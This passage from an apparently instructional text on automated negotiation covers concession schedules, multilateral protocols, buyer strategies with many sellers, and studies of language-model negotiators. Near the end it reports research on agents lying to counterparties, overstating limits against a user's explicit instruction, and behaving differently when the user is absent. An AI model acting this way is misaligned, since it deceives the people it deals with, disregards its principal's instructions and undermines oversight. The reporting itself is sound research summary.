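| Anything worth at least 55 | Refuses 52.50 | No deal |
| Anything at all from round 9 | Accepts in round 9 | 47.25, less than no deal |

All four rows use the same schedule. The second rule differs from the first only in comparing the offer with the previous round's demand, but it loses the deal over 25 cents, and the agent's counter-offer then comes too late.

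The same thing happens when an agent's schedule ends above its reservation value. If the second agent's target is 55 and its reservation value is 40, the next-offer rule makes it refuse 52.50 in round 10, even though it has no further chance and the deal is worth 12.50 more than no deal. An agent that moves last should therefore use a separate rule for the final turn and accept anything above its reservation value. It can then keep a high target for its own offers without losing the final deal. If it meets the same opponent repeatedly, the opponent may learn to save a poor offer for that turn, and the agent's owner may prefer to refuse a few such offers.

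The agent can also walk away on any turn. Baarslag and colleagues point out that an agent whose alternative loses value over time can do better by ending the negotiation early and taking that alternative. In the laptop negotiation, if the other dealer's quote expires after round 6 and the best forecast for the remaining rounds is below 0.35, the school should take the quote before it expires.

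## Negotiating with three or more parties

A third party may have to consent to the same deal, as when a council pays for a school's laptops and has to approve the purchase. Alternatively, the buyer may hold separate talks with several dealers and need only one of them to agree. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) uses "multilateral" only for talks in which all parties seek one joint agreement. The distinction matters for concession because each extra party makes a joint deal harder to reach, while each extra dealer makes a purchase easier.

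### The stacked alternating-offers protocol

In the stacked protocol, each party takes one turn per round, in a fixed order, and everyone sees every offer. On its turn, a party can accept the latest offer, replace it with its own, or walk away, which ends the talks for everybody. An offer becomes a deal once all the other parties have accepted it one after another. A new offer cancels any acceptances of the previous one.

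Suppose the council joins the laptop negotiation. Like the school, it wants a low price and a long warranty, but it prefers late delivery because its new budget starts in five weeks. Its weights are 0.2 for price, 0.4 for delivery and 0.4 for warranty.

| Round | Move | School | Dealer | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | School offers 6,000 euros, 1 week, 12 months | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Dealer replaces it with 6,600, 3 weeks, no warranty | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
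| 1 | Council replaces it with 6,000, 5 weeks, 24 months | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | School replaces it with 6,000, 3 weeks, 12 months | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Dealer replaces it with 6,000, 5 weeks, 12 months | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Council accepts | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 3 | School accepts | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The school turns down the council's offer in round 2 because its own next offer is worth 0.75 to it. By round 3 its aspiration level has dropped to 0.60, so it accepts.

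The dealer made the winning offer in round 2, but the last acceptance came in round 3, so the talks would have failed with a two-round deadline. As in two-party talks, only the party that moves first can still get a deal with an offer made in round N, so the others should reach their targets by round N − 1.

Aydoğan and colleagues also defined a protocol with more feedback, in which every party makes an offer in each round and then all parties vote on each offer. They compared the two protocols in ten three-party scenarios, with three copies of a Conceder agent and a three-minute limit. The stacked protocol gave a higher total utility in all ten, probably because voting slowed the agents to about 3,000 rounds, instead of 15,000. Limiting the number of rounds instead of the time would remove this disadvantage, but they left that comparison for later work.

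### How many rounds n parties need

Suppose n parties divide 100 euros. As in the two-party calculation, each opens by demanding the full amount and then lowers its demand towards its reservation value over N rounds. The opening demands add up to n times the total, so the parties must together concede n − 1 times the total before their demands fit. If they all went down to their reservation values, they would concede (n − 1 + Z) times the total. A deal therefore becomes possible once they have made a fraction (n − 1)/(n − 1 + Z) of their planned concessions.

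Linear agents reach that share at round

**N(n − 1)/(n − 1 + Z)**

and fixed-fraction agents reach it at round

**ln((n − 1 + Z)/Z) / −ln(1 − p)**

With n = 2, these are the two-party formulas. This table gives the first whole round in which the demands fit, for N = 10, Z = 0.2 and p = 20 per cent, with scaled geometric agents added for comparison:

| Parties | Share of planned concession needed | Linear | Fixed fraction, 20% | Scaled geometric, ratio 0.8 |
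|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 91% | 10 | no deal (needs 11) | 8 |
| 5 | 95% | 10 | no deal (needs 14) | 9 |
| 10 | 98% | 10 | no deal (needs 18) | 10 |

The linear and fixed-fraction rules look equally good with two parties but not with three. After ten rounds, three fixed-fraction agents still demand a total of 103.60 euros, and they would have to concede 22 per cent of the remaining distance each round instead of 17 to finish in time. Agents that scale their schedules to the deadline always finish in time, but linear ones do so with almost no rounds left.

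The table keeps the zone of agreement at 0.2 for every group size, which favors larger groups because adding a party usually narrows the zone. If two parties are dividing 100 euros and each has a reservation value of 40, the zone is 20 euros wide. A third party with a reservation value of 10 narrows it to 10 euros, and one with a reservation value of 25 eliminates it.

### A deal that exists but that nobody proposes

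These round counts show when some division would satisfy everyone. With two parties, whatever one does not claim goes to the other, so the agents find that division automatically. With three, the proposer also has to decide how to split the rest between the other two.

Suppose A, B and C are dividing 100 euros. Their reservation values are 10, 50 and 20 euros, and all three lower their demands linearly over ten rounds. In round 9 they demand 19, 55 and 28 euros, which is 2 euros more than the total available. In round 10 they demand 10, 50 and 20, which leaves 20 euros to spare. A moves first, so A's offer in round 10 is the only one that can still succeed. If A keeps 10 and offers the others 45 each, B refuses because 45 is below its reservation value, and the talks fail.

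A could have avoided this by offering B and C the 55 and 28 they demanded in round 9. Both would accept, since they are about to ask for less, and A would keep 17 instead of 10.

When there are several issues, an agent cannot infer the other side's minimum from its offers as easily. In round 3 of the laptop talks, 11 of the 27 possible offers are worth at least 0.60 to the school. Two of those also meet the dealer's level of 0.55, and only one of the two meets the council's level of 0.80. The agents can test only one offer per turn. Over ten rounds, three parties can make at most 28 offers that leave time for everyone to accept. That is enough to try all 27 possible offers here, but would not be enough if there were ten billion.

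As with two parties, conceding to the limit does not guarantee a deal. Zheng and colleagues illustrate a case in which three agents have all reached their reservation values and every offer still falls outside the zone of agreement.

### What counts as a concession to a group

In two-party talks, a concession is an offer that the other side prefers to the previous one. With more parties, a new offer can be better for one and worse for another. If the school changes its round 2 offer to 6,000 euros, three weeks and no warranty, the dealer's utility rises from 0.40 to 0.65 but the council's falls from 0.60 to 0.40.

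In *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, Endriss (2006) compared seven definitions of a concession for the monotonic concession protocol, in which all agents make proposals at the same time. With more than two agents, there is a deal when one agent makes a proposal that each of the others values at least as much as its own.

| Concession | The new proposal must | Talks always end | Someone can always concede |
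|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | be better for every other agent | yes | no |
| Pareto | be better for at least one and worse for none | yes | no |
| Weak | be better for at least one other agent | no | yes |
| Utilitarian | raise the sum of the others' utilities | yes | yes |
| Egalitarian | raise the lowest of the others' utilities | yes | no |
| Nash | raise the product of the others' utilities | yes | only if all utilities are above zero |
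| Egocentric | be worse for the agent that makes it | yes | yes |

Six of the definitions guarantee that the negotiation ends because each concession moves an agent's proposal up a fixed ranking, and the number of possible deals is finite. The weak definition has no such ranking, so an agent could alternate forever between an offer that one opponent prefers and an offer that another prefers, and every switch would count as a concession.

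The last column is about deadlock, where no agent can make a legal concession even if it wants to. Suppose three agents rank three deals in a cycle:

| | Deal X | Deal Y | Deal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Agent 1 proposes X, agent 2 proposes Y and agent 3 proposes Z. Each proposal is unacceptable to one agent, and any switch to another agent's proposal would make one of the other agents worse off, so the strong and Pareto definitions of a concession forbid every switch. (In Endriss's example of this deadlock, the third agent could in fact still concede.) The utilitarian definition allows agent 1 to move from X to Y, because the other agents' total utility rises from 4 to 5.

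Endriss considers deadlock a more serious defect than talks that may never end, because a designer can guarantee an end by tightening the definition of a concession but can remove a deadlock only by loosening it. A deadline strengthens this argument, because it ends the talks anyway.

The definitions also differ in whether agents can enforce them. If an agent breaks the rule for a strong concession, at least one other agent can tell from its own utilities. Enforcing the weak and Pareto definitions requires agents to announce their gains to each other. No single agent can check whether a sum, a minimum or a product has gone up, or plan a concession that raises it, without knowing everyone's private utilities. The egocentric definition is the only one an agent can apply to itself with no information about the others, and every falling aspiration level satisfies it.

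Zeuthen's rule for deciding who concedes does not extend well to three or more parties either. A natural extension measures an agent's risk against the worst of the other proposals. In one of Endriss's examples, the first agent's proposal gives the three agents utilities of (10, 9, 9), and the other two proposals give (8, 10, 5) and (8, 5, 10). The first agent has the lowest risk, 0.2 against 0.5 for the others, so under the rule it must concede. But its proposal is the best compromise of the three, with a product of utilities of 810 against 400 for each of the others, and no proposal it could switch to would lower the other agents' risk. With two parties, the agent with the lower risk always has the proposal with the lower product, but this does not always hold with three.

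### Agreement in finite time

Zheng and colleagues' method avoids these definitions because each agent uses only its own utility function. On its turn, the agent averages the latest offers of all parties, including its own, and sends the acceptable offer closest to that average. This extends the two-party projection rule.

Suppose the parties are negotiating price and warranty, each on a scale from 0 (best for the dealer) to 1 (best for the school), and the latest offers of three parties are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The average of these offers is (0.67, 0.33). An agent with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 values this average at 0.57. If its aspiration level is 0.60, it sends the offer worth 0.60 that is nearest to the average, which is about (0.71, 0.35).

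They also prove that this rule leads to an agreement in finite time if all agents come down to their reservation values in finite time. This again assumes continuous issues, strictly concave utility functions and a zone of agreement that is more than a single point or line. A weighted sum is strictly concave only if every evaluation function is strictly concave too, so linear evaluation functions do not qualify.

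The proof tracks how far each agent has to move the average to make it acceptable to itself. The squares of these distances have a finite sum over the whole negotiation, and their total per round never grows, so the total per round must shrink towards zero. After enough rounds, the average is within any chosen tolerance of being acceptable to everyone. The theorem therefore guarantees agreement only up to a tolerance, and the agents need a rule for accepting offers that are that close. In the worst case the proof allows, halving the distance takes four times as many rounds.

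Finite time can still be far longer than a deadline. In simulations with reservation values of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.001, the averages over 100 random problems were:

| Agents | Rounds to agreement | Product of utilities, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 86 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 97 | 0.90 |

The number of rounds hardly grows once there are more than five agents, which is encouraging for large groups. But no group came close to finishing in ten rounds, and Zheng and colleagues leave hard deadlines to future work.

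They also ask why an agent would concede at all. In their reactive version, each agent lowers its aspiration level by the smallest improvement it has seen from any of the others. If one agent stops conceding, the rest soon stop too. This gives each agent a reason to keep conceding, but it also means that one agent can prevent a deal for everyone. In one simulation with five agents and three issues, the first agent stopped halfway to its reservation value, and the talks stalled although a zone of agreement existed. In the other simulations, no agent was allowed to stop. *Automated Multilateral Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Private Information*, a journal article on the same strategy, describes the algorithms as robust to potential deviations in its experiments.

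### MiCRO with several opponents

MiCRO makes one new offer for each new offer it receives, and it needs to know only its own utilities. When several opponents make offers at different speeds, it needs a rule for which count to match. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) considers three versions. Each makes a new offer as long as the number of different offers it has made does not exceed the highest (MiCRO-Max), the average (MiCRO-Mean) or the lowest (MiCRO-Min) of its opponents' counts.

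MiCRO-Max is easy to exploit. Suppose one party insists on 80 of 100 euros and offers the other two 10 each. If both of the others use MiCRO-Max, each keeps lowering its demand in response to the other's new offers until both accept 10 euros, even though the first party never concedes.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues argue that something similar could happen to MiCRO-Mean. The effect is weaker, though, because two MiCRO-Mean agents facing an opponent who never changes its offer each stop after two different offers. The exploit works only if another party concedes quickly. If one opponent has made nine different offers and the other only one, the average is five, so the agent makes a sixth, which rewards the opponent who held out. MiCRO-Min stops after its second offer in both cases.

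But in its basic form MiCRO-Min can get stuck. Suppose A and C have each made five different offers and B has made four:

1. A is ahead of B, so it repeats an old offer.
2. B could now make a new offer, but it prefers A's offer to its own next one, so it accepts.
3. C rejects A's offer. C is also ahead of B, so it repeats an old offer.

Nobody has made a new offer, so the same thing can happen in every later round. The fix is to count an accepted offer as if the accepting agent had proposed it. B's number then rises to five when it accepts, and A and C can make new offers. This makes sense because accepting a new offer is as much of a concession as proposing it.

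The experiments used the stacked protocol and ten scenarios from the 2015 ANAC competition. The agents were MiCRO-Min and the winners of the three-party competitions of 2015, 2017 and 2018. Every combination of three agents, including those with copies of the same agent, negotiated each scenario six times with the roles swapped.

| Agent | Mean utility (× 100) | Utility when there is a deal (× 100) | Agreement rate |
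|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO-Min | 81.4 | 87.5 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent (2018) | 80.5 | 81.7 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko (2017) | 79.6 | 88.1 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 (2015) | 75.8 | 76.5 | 99.0% |

MiCRO-Min has the highest average, but AgreeableAgent is less than a point behind, and Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues say the difference may not be statistically significant. MiCRO-Min concedes less, but it fails in about 7 per cent of negotiations, compared with fewer than 2 per cent for AgreeableAgent. AgreeableAgent is therefore the better choice for an owner who would lose a lot if a negotiation failed.

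The averages also don't show how much an agent's score depends on its opponents. If all three agents use MiCRO-Min, each gets 0.837 on average, and none would gain by switching to one of the other three strategies. Three copies of PonPoko are stable in the same sense but get only 0.746 each. But against one MiCRO-Min agent and one PonPoko agent, MiCRO-Min is the worst choice of the four, scoring 0.631 compared with 0.701 for AgreeableAgent.

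MiCRO-Min also inherits the weakness of ignoring the deadline, and this weakness gets worse with more parties. When the school, the dealer and the council all use MiCRO-Min, they find no offer that suits all three before the dealer has worked down to its twelfth-best offer. The school and the dealer needed eight rounds when they negotiated alone.

### One buyer and many sellers

Unlike adding parties to a joint negotiation, adding sellers makes a deal more likely when a buyer negotiates with each one separately, because the buyer needs only one to agree. In the resource-dependent tactics of Faratin and colleagues, an agent already concedes less when more partners remain. Xu and Zhu (2026) calculate how much less in *Parallelism or Concession?*.

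In one model, a buyer must purchase one item and has time for only one round of talks before its deadline. It chooses how many sellers to contact at once, m, and sets the same maximum price for every conversation. A seller accepts if that price covers its own minimum, which happens with probability q, so the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − (1 − q)^m. The buyer pays a small cost for each conversation, a penalty if nobody accepts, and a cost for backing out of each acceptance beyond the one it needs.

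The best maximum price provably never rises as the number of conversations grows, if each further gain in the probability of acceptance costs at least as much as the one before. Intuitively, a higher maximum price makes the purchase more expensive whenever it succeeds. A buyer with only one conversation needs that price to have a good chance of a deal, but with a dozen more running, a better chance in each adds little to the overall chance.

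If we set the average seller's minimum price at 1,000 euros, sellers' minimum prices in one of their examples are spread evenly from about 480 to 1,520 euros. The item is worth 1,400 euros to the buyer. Failure costs 200 euros, each conversation 10 and each surplus acceptance 50.

| | One conversation | Thirteen conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Best maximum price | 1,040 | 648 |
| Chance that a given seller accepts | 54% | 16% |
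| Chance of a purchase | 54% | 90% |
| Expected profit | 92 | 465 |

To be 90 per cent sure of a deal with a single seller, the buyer would have to offer 1,416 euros, more than the item is worth to it. The buyer does best with thirteen conversations, even though twenty sellers are available, because each extra conversation adds less than the last. With thirteen, it already has to turn away 1.2 surplus acceptances on average.

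Xu and Zhu calculated the best plan for 1,944 combinations of market conditions. A buyer that always held one conversation captured 61 per cent of the gains from the best plan, and one that always contacted every seller captured 86 per cent. Wider differences between sellers' prices help a buyer whose best plan gives each seller less than an even chance of accepting, because it is looking for bargains, but hurt a buyer that needs each seller to be more likely than not to accept.

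The advice depends on there being only one round of talks. If the buyer could cheaply try again after a refusal, contacting sellers one after another would do at least as well. The sellers in the model also do not bargain, so the result gives a walk-away price for each conversation but not the offers to make before reaching it.

The most dangerous assumption is that sellers' minimum prices are independent. When a shortage raises everyone's costs, thirteen sellers may all refuse for the same reason. In a similar market with strongly correlated prices, a plan that assumed independence earned 42 euros on the same scale, instead of the predicted 519. The best plan that allowed for the correlation earned 169 euros. It contacted 4 sellers instead of 14 and made each an offer with a 36 per cent chance of being accepted, instead of 15 per cent.

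## Letting a language model make the counter-offer

The agents described so far exchange offers as structured data, such as a price, a date and a warranty. Many suppliers negotiate by email or chat instead, and a large language model can read and write those messages. Walmart already uses language-model agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026).

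An owner can divide the work between the model and ordinary code in three ways:

1. The model decides what to offer and writes the message. The owner only has to describe its preferences and limits in a prompt, and the model can respond to a term that nobody listed in advance.
2. A formula or solver computes the offer, and the model puts it into words. The agent then applies the weights and the schedule exactly, and a persuasive message from the other side cannot move the price.
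3. The model decides, and a checker inspects each message before it goes out and blocks those that break the rules. The owner keeps the model's flexibility and can still enforce a limit.

Results differ a lot between models, and companies replace their models every few months, so a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

### Whether models act on the weights they are given

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten issues, including price, delivery, down payment, car model and warranty. Each side's utility was a private weighted sum with randomly drawn weights. The prompts left out the numerical weights and instead labeled each preference as critical, important or flexible and gave its direction, such as a lower price.

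In the 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side named and was only weakly related to either side's price weight. A buyer who puts a heavy weight on price should pay less than one who cares mainly about the interior, because the second buyer can give way on price to get the interior it wants. Cosentino and colleagues did not set the opening price, so its link to the final price is a correlation, and the coarse labels in the prompts hid some of the differences between weights. Even so, an agent whose prompt calls price critical should get a different deal from one whose prompt calls it flexible.

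They also told some of the agents what the other side cared about, using the same three labels. Each row of the table covers 100 negotiations, and on the utility scale 0 is the agent's limit and 1 is its ideal deal:

| Who knows the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
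| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Sellers who knew the buyer's priorities did worse than sellers who didn't, and the buyers gained. The models had taken in the information. By the middle of the talks, more than 70 per cent of the seller priorities listed in an informed buyer's written reasoning were correct. But the sellers mostly used what they knew to please the buyer, without asking for anything in return. When the two sides wanted different options on an issue such as the car model or the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got about the same price as sellers who didn't.

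In a second experiment, both agents had to plan a trade before every offer by naming something to concede and something to demand. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 per cent, and the deals were no closer to the Pareto frontier. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for a 7,000-dollar trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it would add the accessories if the allowance went back down to 5,000. Each proposal makes sense alone, but both sides were demanding a gain on the trade-in. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. The buyer again gained when only the seller was informed, and the planning step brought no clear benefit.

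When both sides had the information, the average distance to the Pareto frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053. So the models found better joint deals when they knew more, but the informed side didn't get the benefit.

Some models are much better than others at finding trades. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a job-offer exercise from an MBA negotiation course, with several issues and up to six rounds. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself 20 times, and the score was the joint gain as a share of the maximum possible. Pairs of trained business students averaged 0.874 on the same exercise.

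| Model | On its own | With planning modules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

One of the two modules tracks the other side's preferences, and the second sets goals and tactics for each round. The modules helped the weaker models most. The give-and-ask template in the car experiment structured only one turn at a time, which may be why it didn't help.

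A high joint gain shows that a strong model can find the trades implied by its utility weights, but not that it bargains well for its own side, since here both sides were the same model. The model's success at finding trades is hard to reconcile with *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), an earlier comparison of models with people, which found that models anchored at the extremes of the bargaining zone regardless of their leverage, and that better models did not negotiate better.

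### Delay, losses and a ten-round price haggle

Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with the theoretically best play. A buyer who knows the demand for a product negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who doesn't. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes the best possible moves given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. The prompts contained the payoff formulas and the probabilities, but no advice on what to offer.

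In 9,840 negotiations, the models reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Ignoring any loss from delay, they captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus. If the surplus shrinks with every round, the extra rounds reduce it by 21 to 34 per cent, depending on how patient the parties are.

The strongest models took 3.25 rounds and captured 98.9 per cent of the surplus, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0 per cent. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. The models that accepted these contracts had been given the payoff formula but still agreed to deals below their reservation value.

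The owner's choice of model also affects how the surplus is split. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer got 70 per cent of the surplus with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50 per cent with Google's Gemini and 40 per cent with OpenAI's. The prompt had a larger effect, as the patience it gave each side accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares in the experiment. An owner can therefore tell its agent to act more patient than the owner is, which serves a similar purpose to a Boulware schedule. Both sides could see the stated patience, so the effect may be smaller when the other side has to guess it.

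Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, tested 13 models on price alone, with a limit of ten rounds. Each played 1,800 negotiations against a simulated party, in a third of which no deal was possible. For comparison, three simple programs gave up 1, 10 or 30 per cent of their remaining distance with each offer, which is fixed-fraction geometric concession. These are some of the results for negotiations with a bargaining zone. The last column is the share of the zone that the agent won, with a failed negotiation counting as zero:

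| Agent | Deals | Share of the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.531 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 |
| Fixed fraction, 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 |
| Fixed fraction, 10% | 94.5% | 0.290 |
| Fixed fraction, 1% | 92.2% | 0.273 |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini did better than the three programs. But the programs are weak opponents, because none of them scales its concessions to the deadline. The comparison included no linear or scaled geometric schedule, so it doesn't show that a model beats a well-chosen formula.

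The 1 per cent program reached a deal 92 per cent of the time but won only 0.296 of the zone in those deals, a surprisingly small share for an agent that gives up less than a tenth of its distance in ten rounds. It probably got most of them by accepting offers from the simulated party, which also concedes a fraction of its remaining distance each round.

Zhang and colleagues found that, as in the car sales, the models did not act well on the information they had. All 13 models won less when the simulated party's messages carried real hints about its attitude. The loss ranged from 0.009 of the zone for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities for the other side's hidden type closed only 1 per cent of its gap to the best possible play.

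### Deadlines in seconds and deadlines in rounds

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, gave pairs of agents 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on a job offer with several issues. Each message also used up the time it would take to speak it at 150 words a minute. When two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest were told the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 4 per cent of 300 negotiations. They reached a deal in 32 per cent when every message also showed the seconds left, and in 98 to 100 per cent when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of seconds.

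The model could therefore negotiate within a tight limit if it could count turns. Its offers were about equally good with and without the countdown, but the other side was over six times as likely to accept them with it. A reminder to act with urgency that gave no number worked even better than the countdown.

In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues also tried telling agents to work out the elapsed time for themselves. These are the shares of negotiations that ended in a deal, with 300 negotiations behind each figure:

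| What the agents were told | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit, once at the start | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| To track the time themselves | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| Time left, on every turn | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

Tracking time helped only two of the three models, while showing the time left helped all three. Models that produce long reasoning before each message also use up time by reasoning. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per message, sent about 2.5 messages per negotiation, and made a deal in 3.3 per cent of cases even with the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exceed a 4 per cent deal rate in any setting.

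These limits are harsh, and without the simulated speech GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal every time it had two minutes or more. Still, an owner should set the limit in rounds where possible. If the real deadline is a time of day, the surrounding program should include the time left in every prompt.

### A solver that computes the offer

Code can take over the calculation and leave the judgement to the model. Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built an agent for two parties dividing camping supplies, where each item is worth a different number of points to each side. The agent uses GPT-4o for its decisions and GPT-4o-mini to work out the other side's preferences. On each turn it does the following:

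1. It asks about the other side's priorities early on. If the answer is unclear, it assumes that they are the opposite of its own.
2. It compares the other side's last two offers. If the new one leaves the other side fewer points, the agent treats it as generous, and if it leaves more, as greedy.
3. The model picks a cap on the agent's own score and a number λ from 0 to 1 for how selfish to be. A linear program then finds the offer that maximises *own score + (1 − λ) × other side's score* without exceeding the cap.
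4. The solver repeats this for nearby values of λ and for lower caps. The model rates the best offers by how likely the other side is to accept them and how well they fit a negotiating tactic, and sends the one with the highest combined rating.

On average, the model set λ to about 0.9 against a greedy partner, 0.5 against a neutral one and 0.3 against a generous one, so the agent played a form of tit-for-tat.

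In the laptop negotiation, suppose the school's agent caps its own score at 0.70. With λ = 0.5, the best offer is worth 0.65 to each side, with a total of 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.975. With λ = 0.9, the best offer is worth 0.70 to the school and 0.30 to the dealer, because 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.73, while the even offer totals 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.715. But the cap also rules out an offer worth 0.80 to the school and 0.50 to the dealer, which is better for both sides than 0.70 and 0.30. The rule for choosing counter-offers avoids this mistake by setting a minimum for the agent's own score and maximising the other side's.

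Assuming opposite priorities is also risky. If the other side has the same priorities, the solver will propose trades that look good for both sides but are bad for the other side.

Kwon and colleagues ran 100 negotiations of each kind against another GPT-4o agent:

| | Own score in deals | Other side's score in deals | Talks abandoned | Own average, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the solver steps | 24.31 | 14.50 | 16% | 21.22 |
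| Without them | 20.75 | 16.83 | 4% | 20.12 |

The solver raised the average score by 3.6 points in completed deals but by only 1.1 points across all negotiations, because the agent walked away more often. The averages imply that a failed negotiation was worth 5 points. The agent leaves if the other side makes no concession for three turns in a row, or if it twice makes an offer worth less than no deal. Against a partner instructed to be greedy, the agent abandoned 85 per cent of the talks and averaged 7.9 points. The solver gets the arithmetic right, but the model's choices and the fixed rule for leaving still determine whether there is a deal.

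### A schedule that computes the price

In Nguyen and colleagues' freight broker, the time-based schedule sets the offer in each round. If the broker uses a language model, the model only translates offers into messages.

The formula for the shape uses the gap between floor and target, which in the simulations was half the spread between floor and maximum. A 2 per cent spread therefore gives β = 3 (Conceder), a 6 per cent spread gives β = 1 (linear), and a 15 per cent spread gives β = 0.4 (Boulware).

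Nguyen and colleagues compared this formula with GPT-OSS 20B, a fairly small model that set its own prices. Both faced the five scripted types of carrier at these three spreads, and both saw the target change during the talks:

| | Formula | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Savings in deals | 0.690 | 0.642 |
| Deals with Hardliners | 4.4% | 32.9% |
| Deals with carriers that barely move after one early drop | 24.4% | 60.9% |
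| Retracted offers per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

The difference in overall deal rate was not statistically significant, but the difference in savings was. Multiplying deal rate by savings gives 0.444 for the formula and 0.447 for the model, so they perform about equally if a missed load costs no more than paying the maximum rate. If it costs more, the model performs better. The model's prompt allowed it to go above the target, up to the maximum, while the formula stops at the target.

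The model's clear weakness was inconsistency. It took back an offer more than twice per negotiation, though its prompt was deliberately written without a rule against this. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes the same behaviour, mostly in smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini.

The formula also did well against carriers played by GPT-OSS 20B, with deals in 75.8 per cent of 6,750 negotiations and savings of 0.707. The model was an easier opponent than the scripts, and its Hardliners agreed 52.9 per cent of the time. The formula offers some protection against manipulation because it never processes the carrier's text, but something still has to read the price from the carrier's message and could misread it.

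The broker's messages in that test came from templates, so the test doesn't show what a model might add when it words an offer. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (October 2026), agents made 5.0 offers on average when their user was part of the conversation and 2.9 when the user wasn't. Without the user, they also presented flexible preferences as fixed in 17.35 per cent of negotiations, up from 2.92 per cent. One user had called a figure a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. Presenting flexible preferences as fixed was barely associated with better results.

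Language models also tell outright lies. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues measured lie rates of about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much lower rates for xAI's models. A formula can fix the price in a message without making the rest of the message true. An owner that wants honest messages should use templates or check the text as well as the price.

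### A checker between the agents

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a standard that Google announced in 2025 for messages between agents from different organisations. It defines how messages travel, but it doesn't test whether an offer is legal or sensible. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, put a program in between that compares every message with a set of rules before passing it on. For alternating offers, the rules are roughly these:

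- Turn numbers go up by one.
- The two sides' latest claims on an issue add up to no more than the whole.
- Nobody can change the deadline.
- An agent may not make an offer that is worse for itself two turns in a row without stating a reason.

If a message breaks a strict rule, the checker sends it back to the agent with an error. If it only looks like a mistake, the checker marks it and lets it through.

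In the experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of A and B. A unit of A was worth 2 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and B was the reverse. The best deal gives each agent everything it values most, for a total of 400. Splitting both issues evenly gives 300, or 75 per cent. Albayaydh and Zhao ran each condition 30 times with each of two models:

| Model and condition | Deals | Efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
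|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, structured messages | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, structured and checked | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout, free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout, structured messages | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout, structured and checked | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |
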